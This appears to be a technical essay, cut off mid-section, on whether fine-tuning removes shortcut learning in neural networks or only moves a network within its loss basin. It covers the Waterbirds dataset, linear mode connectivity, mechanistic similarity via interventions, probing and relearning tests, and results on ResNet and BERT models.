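# Does fine-tuning remove learned shortcuts, or only move a model within its loss basin?

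## Background: shortcuts, fine-tuning and loss basins

Shortcut learning occurs when a neural network learns to predict a label from an attribute that merely accompanies the label in the training data. An image classifier may learn to recognise cows by the grass they usually stand on. Fine-tuning means training an already trained network on new data, and it is the usual way to adapt a network to a new task or correct a fault in it. Some research on the geometry of neural networks suggests that fine-tuning moves a network only within a region where all the good solutions make decisions in the same way. If so, the classifier would still depend on grass rather than the cow after fine-tuning on better pictures.

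In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019), Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues built the Waterbirds dataset by placing photographed birds on backgrounds of water or land. The task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds. In the training set, 95% of the waterbirds appear on water and 95% of the landbirds on land (*Transfer Learning under Group-Label Shift*, 2025). Only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land. Sagawa and colleagues fine-tuned a ResNet-50, a standard image network, on these images. It reached 97.3% average accuracy on test images, but only 60.0% on the worst of the four combinations of bird and background. The network had fitted every training image, including the 56 exceptions, so it had presumably memorised many of the exceptions without learning much from them about birds.

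Now suppose someone resumes training on better pictures. The new set might show both kinds of bird equally often on both backgrounds, or show birds cut out against plain white. Accuracy on the new pictures will very likely rise, but the network may still use the background when there is one.

### Shortcuts and the tests that miss them

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen et al., 2020) defines a shortcut as a decision rule that fits the training data and works on new test data from the same source, but fails on data from a different source, where the intended rule still works. An ordinary test set, made by randomly splitting the original data, therefore cannot expose a shortcut.

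"Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks" gives a toy example in which a network has to distinguish stars from moons. In the training images, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left and the moons at the top left or bottom right. A small fully connected network easily classified new images of this kind, but guessed at random once position no longer correlated with shape, because it had learned to classify by position. Classifying by shape would have worked equally well on the training set, as would counting white pixels, since the moons were smaller. People decide that shape is the core attribute, meaning the one that defines the label, and nothing in the training data indicates that choice.

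The cow example comes from *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018). A commercial labelling service returned "cow" with 0.99 confidence for an animal on an alpine pasture. For a cow on a beach, its top five labels included water, beach and seashore, but not cow. This example is an anecdote, but the paper also reports measurements on images from automatic wildlife cameras, each fixed in one place. A network trained on images from ten camera locations misclassified 19.06% of new images from those locations and 41.04% of images from other locations. A new location also brings new lighting and a new camera angle, so the background cannot explain the whole gap. When the team cropped each image to a box around the animal, both error rates fell by more than half, but the network still misclassified 8.14% of images from the training locations and 19.56% from the others.

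Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020), in *Noise or Signal*, isolated the effect of the background better. They cut objects out of photographs from ImageNet, the standard image-recognition dataset, and pasted each one onto a background from its own class or from a random class. Both versions contain the same object and the same pasting artefacts, so any difference in accuracy comes from the background. For networks trained on ImageNet, the difference was 6 to 14 percentage points. For 87.5% of the objects, the team found a background that made the classifier answer with the background's class.

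The effect persists in newer architectures. Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026), in *How Far Is Too Far?*, tested 35 models, including convolutional networks, vision transformers and models trained jointly on images and text. All 35 lost accuracy as the background became less related to the object, with a drop of roughly 9 to 19 points between the closest pairings and the most distant. A minority of backgrounds, more often human settings than natural ones, had the opposite effect. A network that loses 15 points on a strange background still depends mostly on the object. Reliance on a shortcut in ordinary photographs is therefore a matter of degree, and testing whether a method removes the shortcut requires measuring how much that reliance changes.

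### Simplicity bias

Training can produce a network that relies on the background even when the animal would be an equally good or better predictor. Geirhos and colleagues attribute this to the architecture, the data, the loss function and the optimisation procedure. Once a network has found one simple predictor, the usual classification loss does little to make it learn others. Gradient training, which adjusts the weights in many small steps that each lower the loss, also tends to find simple functions first, a tendency called simplicity bias.

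*The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) measures the simplicity of an attribute by the smallest number of straight pieces that a decision boundary needs to reach the best possible accuracy with that attribute alone. One piece is enough if all positive examples lie to the right of zero and all negative ones to the left, while a boundary between classes that alternate in k slabs along the line needs k−1 pieces.

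With this definition they proved a theorem about a network with one hidden layer. Each input has one linear coordinate, one coordinate with three slabs, and many coordinates of pure noise. Either of the first two alone predicts the label perfectly. After a few steps of gradient descent, the network's weights on the linear coordinate are roughly √d times as large as those on the slab coordinate, where d is the number of input coordinates. The slab weights hardly move from their random starting values. This holds even when the linear coordinate separates the classes by a much narrower margin, so the network relies on the simpler attribute even though this makes it less robust.

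The team then ran the experiment on images. In each image, they stacked a handwritten digit on a photograph, always pairing a zero with a car and a one with a truck. Four standard architectures reached 100% accuracy. Randomising the photograph left their outputs essentially unchanged, while randomising the digit scrambled them. The photographs were learnable, since one of the four architectures reached 95.4% accuracy when the team trained it on them alone. A further experiment on synthetic data is more troubling, because fully connected networks relied exclusively on a simple attribute that predicted the label only 95% of the time, even though each complex attribute always predicted it. The networks stopped at about 95% test accuracy, but reached 100% once the team deleted the simple attribute from the data.

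It is less clear how far this carries over to natural data. Shah and colleagues conjecture that it does. In *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) observe that earlier demonstrations used partly artificial data because nobody had a general definition of a "feature". They define the bias rigorously and establish it, again for networks with one hidden layer. The bias seems milder on photographs. Xiao and colleagues found that more accurate models tend to depend less on backgrounds, which is hard to explain if networks learn only the simplest attribute.

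The extreme version is useful because it lets experimenters install a shortcut at will. In *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity*, Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues (2023) added a box of 3×3 pixels to small photographs, with the box's position indicating the class. A network trained on such images relies almost entirely on this artificial shortcut, or cue, rather than on the object. Experimenters can then move the box, delete it or swap the photograph behind it, and see whether the predictions change. Much of the evidence about fine-tuning and shortcuts comes from images of this kind, where the shortcut is easier to learn and cleaner than a natural cue such as a meadow.

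### The loss as a landscape

A neural network computes its output from the input and a list of adjustable numbers, its weights. ResNet-50 has about 25 million weights, so each possible setting θ of them is a point in a space with about 25 million dimensions, called the weight space. Each point is a complete network with its own behaviour. The loss L(θ) measures how badly the network at θ predicts the labels in a dataset, averaged over the examples. We can picture L as height above the weight space. Training starts at a random point and moves downhill.

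Fine-tuning uses the same procedure as the original training, but it starts from the trained network, including its shortcut. The loss landscape also changes because the loss depends on the data, so weights that gave a low loss on the old pictures may give a high loss on the new ones. Ordinary fine-tuning updates all the weights using the usual loss with no added term. It moves downhill from the trained network and stops at the first point where the loss is low enough.

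Loss alone does not show how a network makes its predictions. On a biased dataset, a network that relies on the background and one that relies on the animal's shape can have equally low loss at different points in weight space. Lubana and colleagues start with such a pair and ask what lies between the two networks in weight space, and whether fine-tuning would move a model from one to the other.

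### Barriers and basins

The simplest way to explore the ground between two networks θ₁ and θ₂ is to walk in a straight line:

γ(t) = (1−t)θ₁ + tθ₂, with t running from 0 to 1.

The interpolated network is the first network at t = 0 and the second at t = 1. At t = ½, each of its weights is the average of the corresponding weights in the two networks. Each point in between is also a network that can be run on the data, and researchers compute the loss at a series of values of t.

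To decide whether there is a hill on the way, one needs a baseline, because the two ends may differ in height. The natural baseline is the straight-line average of the end losses, (1−t)L(θ₁) + tL(θ₂). The loss barrier is the most by which the loss on the path exceeds it:

B(θ₁, θ₂) = max over t of [ L(γ(t)) − (1−t)L(θ₁) − tL(θ₂) ].

Suppose two networks have losses of 0.10 and 0.14. The baseline halfway between them is the average, 0.12. If the network made by averaging their weights has a loss of 0.55, the excess at the midpoint is 0.55 − 0.12 = 0.43. The barrier is therefore at least 0.43, and higher if the excess is larger elsewhere on the line. A two-class classifier that always gives each class a probability of one half has a cross-entropy loss of about 0.69, so if the losses here are measured the same way, the averaged network is close to guessing.

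Two networks are linearly connected when there is no loss barrier on the straight line between them, meaning that L(γ(t)) ≤ (1−t)L(θ₁) + tL(θ₂) at every point on the line. Yunis (2026) notes in *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* that the same inequality defines a convex function. The loss of a neural network is not convex, so linear connectivity is surprising. Whether two networks are linearly connected also depends on the dataset. The loss may stay flat along the line for pictures with a cue but rise for the same pictures without it.

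A basin is a region of weight space in which every pair of low-loss networks is linearly connected. The definition covers every pair because, even if A is linearly connected to B and B to C, the line from A to C may still cross a region of higher loss, as in a curved valley. Neyshabur, Sedghi and Zhang (2020), in *What is being transferred in transfer learning?*, exclude such curves by requiring a basin to be a convex set, one that contains the whole segment between any two of its points. The loss must be nearly constant on average inside the set and higher just beyond its edge.

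Yunis tested whether regions like this exist in real networks by splitting one training run into many branches that shared an early stretch and then received the data in different orders. He mixed the weights of all the final networks in random proportions. When the branches had split off late enough, the mixtures almost always had lower training loss than the final networks nearest to them. The distances between the final networks were also comparable to the distance covered by the whole training run, so the flatness was not an artefact of examining a very small region.

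### Why the order of the neurons matters

A barrier between two networks can arise for a reason that has nothing to do with how they decide. Consider a network with two hidden neurons and a single number as input,

f(x) = relu(w₁x) + relu(w₂x),

where relu leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero. The data consist of the inputs x = 1 and x = −1, and the target is 1 for both. With weights (1, −1) the first neuron fires for x = 1 and the second for x = −1, the output is 1 each time, and the squared loss is zero. With weights (−1, 1) the neurons have exchanged jobs. The output for every x is the same as before and so is the loss.

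The midpoint of the two weight vectors is (0, 0), where the network outputs 0 for every input and has a squared loss of 1. Elsewhere on the line, the output for both data points is |1−2t|, so the loss is (1−|1−2t|)², which is zero at the ends and 0.25 a quarter of the way along. The barrier between the two networks is therefore 1, even though they compute the same function. Swapping the two neurons of the second network changes its weights to (1, −1), which removes the barrier because both networks then have the same weights.

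The neurons in a layer of n can be put in n! orders without changing the function the network computes, and nothing makes two separately trained networks end up with matching orders. Lubana and colleagues cite a conjecture by Entezari and co-workers that reordering would remove the barrier between any two solutions that ordinary training finds, and they describe later work as corroborating it. Yunis reports that the claim holds for wide networks but fails for standard ResNets. In either case, a barrier is evidence about how two networks make decisions only if someone has first tried to match their neurons. This is less of a problem for a fine-tuned network, because it inherits its neuron order from the original network. It is a problem when comparing a network that relies on a cue with one trained separately without it, so Lubana and colleagues measure that barrier both before and after reordering.

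### Curved paths

The loss can rise along the straight line between two solutions even when another path between them keeps it low. In the two-neuron network above, a detour helps little, because the only two zero-loss settings are isolated points and any path between them must pass through a setting where the output for one of the two inputs is 0. Adding a third neuron with weight 0 changes this. The start is now (1, −1, 0) and the goal is (−1, 1, 0). A path of three straight segments connects them, passing through (0, −1, 1) and then (−1, 0, 1). At every point on this path, the positive weights add up to 1 and the negative ones to −1, so the output stays at 1 for both inputs and the loss stays at zero. The direct line still passes through (0, 0, 0), where the loss is 1.

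Large networks have many spare neurons. According to Yunis, two groups, Draxler's and Garipov's, found fairly simple low-loss paths between separately trained solutions, and later theory explained these paths roughly as moving a solution into the unused capacity. Lubana and colleagues connect two networks, θ₁ and θ₂, with a quadratic curve, (1−t)²θ₁ + 2t(1−t)θ₁₂ + t²θ₂, and train the extra point θ₁₂ so that the loss stays low along the curve. They easily find such curves even between a network that relies on a cue and one that does not.

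If curved low-loss paths connect nearly all networks, the existence of such a path hardly distinguishes one network from another. For this reason, Neyshabur and colleagues place two networks in the same "basin" only if a straight low-loss path connects them. The argument about shortcuts depends on the same restriction.

### The argument in three steps

The case against fine-tuning as a cure for shortcuts now fits in three lines:

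1. A network that starts from trained weights and undergoes ordinary fine-tuning stays in the basin where it started.
2. Networks in one basin share a mechanism, meaning that their predictions depend on the same attributes of the input.
3. So if the original network relied on a shortcut, the fine-tuned one does too.

Neyshabur and colleagues found no barrier between networks fine-tuned from the same pretrained weights, which supports the claim that fine-tuned networks stay in the same loss basin. The claim about shared mechanisms comes from Lubana and colleagues, whose abstract states that a lack of linear connectivity implies dissimilar mechanisms. In other words, if reordering cannot remove the barrier between two networks, they make decisions differently. The argument depends on the converse, that two networks with no barrier between them make decisions in similar ways. This does not follow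 from the abstract's statement. It may still be true of trained networks, but showing this requires experiments or a separate proof.

There is some reason to doubt the claim in general. Yunis compared the networks at the corners of his flat regions and found that they shared noticeably fewer correct predictions than their individual accuracies would suggest, at least where those accuracies were below 100%. This does not refute the claim, because networks can disagree on particular images and still rely on the same attributes, but it does mean that networks in the same basin can compute different functions.

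Lubana and colleagues conclude only that fine-tuning on clean data "may not improve" the robustness of a network that learned to rely on a spurious attribute. They also suggest that if networks with different mechanisms lie on opposite sides of a barrier, a training procedure that deliberately moves a network across that barrier might end its reliance on the shortcut.

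## What it means to share a mechanism, and to remove a shortcut

To test whether networks in one basin share a mechanism, Lubana and colleagues change one attribute of the input at a time and compare how the networks respond. Comparing the networks' weights would not work because weights depend on the order of the neurons, and comparing accuracy on ordinary test images would not expose a shortcut.

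### Interventions and invariance

Lubana and colleagues base their definition on an idealised account of how images arise. Each image starts as a list of numbers z = (z₁, …, zₘ), one for each attribute. For the cow pictures, z₁ might encode the animal's shape, z₂ the background and z₃ the lighting. A generating process turns the list into an image x and a label y. They assume that the entries vary independently, so P(z) = P(z₁)P(z₂)···P(zₘ), and that different lists give different images, so an image determines its list.

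A unit intervention sets one entry to a chosen value α and leaves the rest unchanged. To intervene on an existing image, one recovers its list, changes the entry and generates the image again. For example, a cow on grass becomes the same cow, in the same light, on a beach. The new image keeps the original label.

A network is invariant to interventions on attribute i if they do not raise its loss on the dataset D:

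L(θ; D) = average over α of L(θ; D with zᵢ set to α).

I(θ) is the set of interventions to which the network with parameters θ is invariant. Two networks are mechanistically similar if I(θ₁) = I(θ₂). For example, a network that classifies animals only by shape is invariant to changes of background and lighting. Another network with the same two invariances is mechanistically similar to it, even if it is less accurate or confuses different pairs of animals.

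With ten attributes, an experimenter could change 1,023 combinations, but Lubana and colleagues prove that the ten single interventions are enough. Suppose that neither a change of lighting nor a change of background affects a network's prediction. Changing the lighting in a picture leaves the prediction the same, and so does then changing the background of the relit picture, so the network is also invariant to both changes together. Each intervention has to act on a different attribute. If one rotated the object clockwise and another rotated it back, the orientation would end up unchanged, and a network sensitive to orientation would look invariant to the combination.

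The proof depends on the attributes varying independently, because it assumes that the network's invariance to background changes also holds for the relit picture, which was not in the original data. When the attributes are independent, a large enough dataset already contains similar pictures, so a test on the dataset covers them. If the attributes are correlated, the network may respond to background changes in such pictures, and the test will miss it.

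The proof also assumes that each individual prediction stays the same, whereas the definition concerns the average loss. New backgrounds could correct a hundred mistakes and introduce a hundred others without changing the average loss. If both kinds of bird appear equally often on both backgrounds in the test set, reshuffling the backgrounds produces a set with the same statistics, so the average loss stays the same even if the network depends heavily on the background. The average loss reveals reliance on a shortcut only when the shortcut predicts the label before the intervention. Lubana and colleagues meet this condition by tying an artificial cue to the label. This breaks their assumption that attributes are independent, but they can still change the cue and the photograph separately, which is what matters in practice.

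The same interventions can be used to define a stricter notion of connectivity. Applying one intervention to a whole dataset produces a counterfactual test set. Two networks are mechanistically connected along a path if there is no loss barrier on any of these test sets. The curved paths between a network that relies on a cue and one that does not fail this condition. Loss is low along the curve on the kind of images used to find it, but networks at different points on the curve respond differently when the cue or the photograph changes.

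### Three datasets and four tests

Lubana and colleagues built three datasets in which they can make such changes exactly. The first is the set of small photographs with a box as the cue, made from the ten classes of CIFAR-10. The second uses CIFAR-100, whose hundred classes they number with two digits. The colour of the box gives one digit and its position the other, so a network needs both to name the class from the box. The third, Dominoes, is a variant of the stacked images of Shah and colleagues. It joins each CIFAR-10 photograph to a small greyscale picture of clothing from Fashion-MNIST, and the type of garment gives the class of the photograph. In all three, they also vary the share of training images that carry a cue.

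They then measure accuracy on four versions of the test images. The first keeps the cue, and the second removes it. The third gives each image a random cue, so a photograph of a plane may carry the box that stands for cats. The fourth keeps the cue but swaps the photograph for a random one, and the correct answer is the class the cue indicates.

With ten equally common classes, a network that uses only the object's shape, and recognises it perfectly, scores 100% whatever happens to the cue, but 10% when the photograph is random. A network that uses only the cue, and reads it perfectly, scores 100% when the cue is intact, even if the photograph is random. It scores 10% when the cue is missing, because it can only guess, and 10% when the cue is random, because a random cue points to the right class one time in ten.

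| Network | Cue kept | Cue removed | Cue randomised | Image randomised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses only the shape | 100 | 100 | 100 | 10 |
| Uses only the cue | 100 | 10 | 10 | 100 |
| Uses the cue if present, otherwise the shape | 100 | 100 | 10 | 100 |
| Trained only on 2,500 images without cues (measured) | 47.4 | 47.5 | 47.5 | 9.69 |

The network in the third row would pass any test on cue-free images, but when an image has a cue, the cue determines its answer. Training on a mixture of images with and without cues encourages this pattern, and some of Lubana and colleagues' fine-tuned networks come close to it.

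The last row gives the scores of a real network trained without cues. It classifies poorly because it was trained on so few images, but its first three scores are nearly equal and the fourth is at chance. The corresponding network for CIFAR-100 scored 16.4%, 16.5%, 16.4% and 1.19%, where chance is 1%.

The results on Dominoes are less clear-cut. A network trained on photographs alone scored 48.5% without the clothing pictures and 31% with them. It also scored 31% when the garments were random, but only 10.8% when the photographs were random. Adding an unfamiliar picture lowered the network's accuracy, regardless of which garment the picture showed. Comparing accuracy with and without the cue would therefore wrongly suggest that the network relied on it.

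A very low score on the image-randomised test can also mean that a network still depends on the cue. If it has learned to avoid whatever class the cue indicates, it will score below 10%. Lubana and colleagues produced such networks when they left out one part of their method.

The cue-randomised and image-randomised tests use the same kind of picture, a photograph with an unrelated cue, and differ only in whether the photograph or the cue determines the correct answer. The photograph and the cue agree in about 10% of the pictures. In the rest, an answer can match at most one of them, so a network's scores on the two tests cannot add up to more than about 110%. No network can therefore have low loss on both tests, yet the definition of mechanistic connectivity, taken literally, requires both networks to have low loss on every counterfactual test set. The explanation that Lubana and colleagues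 attach to the definition avoids this problem, because it requires only that the loss not rise along the path.

### Hard cases for the definition

Invariance is all-or-nothing, so it doesn't measure how much a network relies on a shortcut. A network that recognises every shape and every cue, but follows the cue in a fraction q of the pictures where the two conflict, scores 100 − 90q percent on the cue-randomised test and 10 + 90q percent on the image-randomised one. If q = 0.3, the scores are 73% and 37%. Neither a network with q = 0.01 nor one with q = 0.99 is invariant to the cue or the shape, so the definition groups them together. A useful report of similarity therefore has to include the scores.

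*Peel, Don't Whack* (Alavi, 2026) uses a finer measure, the change in a network's logits (its raw score for each class, before conversion to probabilities) when an experimenter randomises one attribute. Alavi built a variant of Waterbirds with a faint watermark on some of the pictures. In training, the background agreed with the label 95% of the time and the watermark 90%. An ordinarily trained network relied on both the background, with a measured strength of 4.4, and the watermark, at 2.6. The paper is a single-author preprint, and Alavi discloses that AI tools helped develop the theory, draft the proofs and design the experiments.

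Correlated attributes cause a more serious problem for this definition. Suppose that a network decides by majority vote among the bird's shape, the background and the watermark, and that all three indicate the same answer in every picture. Changing any one of them leaves two votes for the original answer, so no single intervention affects a prediction. By the definition, the network is invariant to all three, even the bird's shape, but changing the background and the watermark together reverses its answer. The proof about single interventions does not apply because the data contain no pictures in which one attribute already indicates a different answer from the other two.

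Alavi found the same effect in trained networks. He added eight artificial shortcuts to pictures of cats and dogs, including a coloured border and a tint. A test that randomised one shortcut at a time and counted changed predictions detected none of them in three of five training runs, because the other seven shortcuts kept the predictions the same. A test that measured changes in the logits detected all eight. So when shortcuts overlap, an experimenter needs either a graded measure, such as the change in logits, or interventions on several attributes at once.

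No such test covers an attribute that nobody thought to vary, since I(θ) contains only interventions that someone has listed. The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) notes that the usual evaluation, accuracy on data without the shortcut, mainly confirms that a model avoids known shortcuts, and that removing a known shortcut can push a model towards an unknown one. When Alavi randomised the backgrounds of the bird pictures during training, accuracy on pictures where only the watermark was misleading fell from 97.3% to 93.5%, because the background had been helping to counteract the watermark. Someone unaware of the watermark would have seen only that the network no longer relied on the background.

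Finally, two networks can have the same invariances and still compute their answers differently inside. The best-known example comes from modular addition, which is addition on a clock face, where 8 + 6 = 2 on a twelve-hour clock. *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023) reports that small networks trained on this task use at least two different algorithms. Both represent the numbers a and b as angles ka and kb, for a handful of frequencies k. A Clock network multiplies these representations to obtain the angle of the sum, and its logit for a candidate answer c is proportional to

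cos(k(a + b − c)).

A Pizza network averages the two representations and then doubles the resulting angle. As *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) sets out, this gives the logit

|cos(k(a − b)/2)| · cos(k(a + b − c)).

Both expressions are largest at the right answer, but the Pizza logit also has a factor that depends on the difference between a and b. On a twelve-hour clock with k = 2π/12, this factor is 1 for 7 + 7 and 0 for 10 + 4, although both sums equal 2. A Pizza network therefore has to compute 10 + 4 using its other frequencies.

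If the attributes are a and b, both networks depend on both attributes and are mechanistically similar. If an experimenter holds the sum of a and b fixed and varies their difference, the logits of the Pizza network change and those of the Clock network do not. Whether the networks count as mechanistically similar therefore depends on how the experimenter divides the input into attributes and whether they measure answers or logits. It may also depend on the level of description. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that, despite their low-level differences, both kinds of network carry out one abstract algorithm, an approximate form of the Chinese remainder theorem.

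This limitation is tolerable for shortcuts, because someone who wants a classifier to ignore the background can accept any circuit that ignores it. But the definition does not support the stronger claim that networks in the same basin work the same way internally.

### Three senses of "removed"

A claim that training has removed a shortcut can mean that the network no longer uses it, no longer encodes it, or would not quickly relearn it. Each meaning requires a different measurement.

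The "use" sense matches Lubana and colleagues' definition. To measure use, an experimenter has to show the network pictures in which the shortcut is present and misleading, then check its answers or, better, its logits. Testing on pictures without the shortcut is not enough, as the third row of the table shows.

A layer of a network encodes an attribute when its activations, the numbers it computes from an image, contain information about that attribute. The standard test is a probe, a small classifier trained to predict the attribute from those activations. If a probe can tell land from water using a layer's activations in a bird classifier, that layer encodes the background, whether or not the rest of the network uses that information. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (Fel, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that screens job applications.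 The model may represent an applicant's gender, as long as its score would stay the same if only the gender were different.

They demonstrate the difference on a version of Waterbirds in which the background always matches the bird during training. They fine-tuned DINOv2, a pretrained vision transformer, and added a penalty for relying on the background. To find the direction v along which the activations z change with the background, they showed 64 birds on both land and water and averaged the difference. One version of the penalty is the square of

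∇s(z) · v,

the rate at which the classifier's score s changes as z moves along v. The other is the square of

(∇s(z) · v)(z · v).

The first is zero only if the score does not depend on the background direction. The second is also zero if the activations have no component along v, so training can make it zero by removing the background from the representation.

Without a penalty, the network reached 51.6% accuracy on the worst combination of bird and background. The penalties raised this to between 93% and 97.7%, so under either formula the network had mostly stopped using the shortcut, but the effect on its activations differed. Under the first formula, the activations for land and water backgrounds stayed separate, and the original probe still detected the background almost perfectly. Under the second, the average activations for land and water merged within each kind of bird, and even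 a newly trained nonlinear probe could not detect the background.

A failed probe doesn't prove that a network has lost information, because the information may have moved. When Fel and colleagues kept the penalty on the original direction throughout training, the network began to encode the background along another direction. In another experiment, they applied LEACE, an erasure method, at a middle layer to make the average activations for land and water equal. A newly trained linear probe then performed close to chance, but a nonlinear probe still scored above 0.98, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Linear probes worked again within two layers.

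A toy case shows how this can happen. The activations for water are (1, 1) or (−1, −1), and those for land are (1, −1) or (−1, 1), each equally often. The average activation for each background is (0, 0), and no straight line separates the two backgrounds, but the product of the two coordinates is 1 for water and −1 for land. Later layers can recover the background by computing such a product.

If a layer carries no information about the background in any form, and all the information the classifier gets from the image passes through that layer, then the classifier cannot use the background. The reverse does not hold, because a network can encode the background and ignore it. A probe can establish that the information is absent from a layer only if the probe is at least as powerful as the part of the network after that layer.

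The remaining sense of removal concerns how easily the shortcut returns. A relearning test resumes training on data in which the shortcut predicts the label, and measures how few examples or steps bring the old behaviour back. A network that still encodes the background but does not use it may need only a small change to its final layer. However, a network that does not encode the shortcut may also relearn it quickly, because some shortcuts are easy to learn from scratch. For example, if the position of a box gives the class, a network that was never trained on such boxes may learn the shortcut almost immediately. The test therefore needs to compare the treated network with one that never learned the shortcut, and the shortcut has left a trace only if the treated network relearns it faster.

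The test's result also depends on the data. A network that already classifies the pictures correctly by shape has little error left to correct, so the shortcut may return slowly even if the network still encodes it. Fel and colleagues derive a related result for a simple linear model in which a penalty suppresses an attribute. The attribute's new representation grows at a rate proportional to the correlation between the attribute and the remaining error, and stops growing when the model has converged. A harder test uses pictures in which the shape is random and only the shortcut predicts the label, so the network can't reduce its error by using shape.

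## Do fine-tuned networks stay in the pre-trained basin?

The argument's first premise is that ordinary fine-tuning leaves a network in the basin where it started. This premise is only about the loss, so researchers can test it on networks with no known shortcut. The argument depends on how a fine-tuned network compares with the pre-trained network it came from, but most of their experiments compare fine-tuned networks with one another.

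### Parents and siblings

In this section, the pre-trained network is the parent, and two networks fine-tuned from it are siblings. The sibling claim is that siblings are linearly connected to each other on the new task. The parent claim is that a fine-tuned network is linearly connected to its parent on the old data. The argument about shortcuts relies on the parent claim, because it uses how the parent makes predictions as evidence of how the fine-tuned network makes them.

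The sibling claim can hold when the parent claim fails, as an example with a single weight θ shows. Let the loss on the old data be (θ² − 1)², which is zero at θ = −1 and θ = 1, and let the loss on the new data be (θ − 1)², which is zero only at θ = 1. The parent starts at θ = −1. Fine-tuning on the new data moves it steadily right, and two runs that stop at slightly different times end at 0.98 and 0.99. There is no barrier between these siblings on the new data. On the old data, the line from the parent to either sibling crosses θ = 0, where the loss is 1, although the loss at both ends is close to zero. Both siblings have therefore left the parent's basin and are in the same new one.

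In this example, the loss on the new data falls all the way from the parent to the sibling, so a test on that data alone would show no barrier and fail to detect the move.

If the new task has different classes, fine-tuning also replaces the parent's final layer with a new one that starts from random weights. The parent then cannot do the new task, and the fine-tuned network cannot do the old one unless its old final layer is reattached. Even when the final layers match, a fine-tuned network can leave the parent's basin without a barrier between the two. Suppose the loss on the old data is 0.1 for the parent, 1.1 for the fine-tuned network and 0.5 halfway between them. The halfway loss is below the average of 0.6, so there may be no barrier, but the fine-tuned network has left the basin. The claim that a network stays in its parent's basin therefore requires low loss at both ends and flat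 loss between them.

### Image classifiers pre-trained on ImageNet

Neyshabur and colleagues fine-tuned an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 on four new tasks. One was detecting five conditions in chest X-rays from the CheXpert dataset. The other three used DomainNet's photographs, clip art and quick sketches of 345 kinds of object, with 50,000 training images per task. The team also trained networks on the same tasks from random weights, then measured test performance and loss along the straight line between pairs of networks.

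They generally found no barrier between siblings, and some points on the line between them were slightly better than either end. Networks trained from random weights had clear barriers between them, and starting both from the same random weights made the barriers only slightly smaller. A shared starting point therefore prevents a barrier only if the starting network has already been trained. For siblings fine-tuned on photographs, the test error averaged 21.1% across the flat region and typically differed from that average by only 0.4 percentage points. When they extended the line beyond the two siblings, they found that both were close to the edge of this region.

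The DomainNet tasks share their classes, so the team could also interpolate between the weights of a network fine-tuned on photographs and one fine-tuned on clip art or sketches. Accuracy rose in the middle of the straight path between them. This supports a common basin more strongly than two runs on the same data could, because the two networks were fine-tuned on different domains.

None of these lines passes through the parent. For photographs, the distance in weight space was 193 between siblings, 815 between networks trained from scratch, and 165 between a fine-tuned network and its parent. If both siblings were 165 from the parent, the three networks form a triangle with sides of 165, 165 and 193. The closest point to the parent on the line between the siblings is then √(165² − 96.5²), or about 134, away from it, which is most of the distance that fine-tuning moved each sibling.

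Short distances do not fully explain the missing barriers either. On the X-rays, the networks trained from scratch were not much farther apart than the siblings (255 versus 200), but they had a barrier between them and the siblings did not.

Neyshabur and colleagues nevertheless conclude that a fine-tuned model "stays in the same basin" as its pre-trained parent, citing the experiment with siblings. They came closer to testing this when they moved one part of a fine-tuned network at a time back towards its pre-trained weights. The network tolerated less disturbance in the layers near the output than in those near the input. However, this test used the new task's data, and moving all the parts together could still produce a barrier that moving each one separately does not. The paper reports neither the loss along the whole line between the fine-tuned and pre-trained weights nor the fine-tuned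 networks' loss on ImageNet.

The network also changes a good deal internally while remaining connected to its siblings. The team compared layers using centred kernel alignment (CKA), which measures how much two layers agree on which pairs of images are similar. A value of 1 means complete agreement and 0 means none. ResNet-50 has a first layer followed by four groups of layers.

| Networks compared | First layer | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 | Group 4 |
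|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parent and fine-tuned network, X-rays | 0.62 | 0.46 | 0.29 | 0.19 | 0.05 |
| Two siblings, X-rays | 0.67 | 0.82 | 0.61 | 0.41 | 0.16 |
| Two networks trained from scratch, X-rays | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.04 |
| Parent and fine-tuned network, clip art | 0.33 | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.15 | 0.50 |

On the X-rays, the similarity between the parent and the fine-tuned network falls from 0.62 in the first layer to 0.05 in the last group, which is about the same as between two unrelated networks. Even the siblings, which have no barrier between them, have a similarity of only 0.16 in the last group. On clip art, which is closer to ImageNet, the last group keeps a similarity of 0.50 to the parent. So even if a fine-tuned network stays in its parent's basin, its late features can be very different from the parent's, at least when the new pictures look very different from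 the old ones.

In *Chair Segments*, Pinto-Alva, Torres and colleagues (2020) repeated the analysis on another vision task, marking which pixels of a picture belong to an object. They too found that networks fine-tuned from the same weights shared a basin, unlike networks trained from scratch.

### BERT models that end in different basins

Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, ran the sibling test on text and found a different result. They used BERT, a pre-trained language model that people adapt to a classification task by adding a final layer and fine-tuning all the weights. They examined 100 networks fine-tuned on MNLI (deciding whether one sentence follows from another), 100 on QQP (deciding whether two questions mean the same thing) and 48 on CoLA (deciding whether an English sentence is acceptable). For MNLI and QQP, the networks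 differed only in the random seed, which determined the starting weights of the new final layer and the order of the training examples. For CoLA, only the order differed.

A network can do well on MNLI by answering "yes" whenever the two sentences share their words. The diagnostic set HANS exposes this shortcut with pairs like "The doctor saw the lawyer" and "The lawyer saw the doctor", where the words match but the second sentence does not follow from the first. Juneja and colleagues scored the networks only on pairs where the right answer is "no", so a network that always uses the shortcut scores zero.

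They first compared the five best and the five worst networks on this test, all fine-tuned from the same pre-trained model on the same data. They measured the loss on ordinary MNLI examples along the lines between the networks in weight space. The best networks were connected to one another, and so were the worst, but loss barriers tended to separate the two groups.

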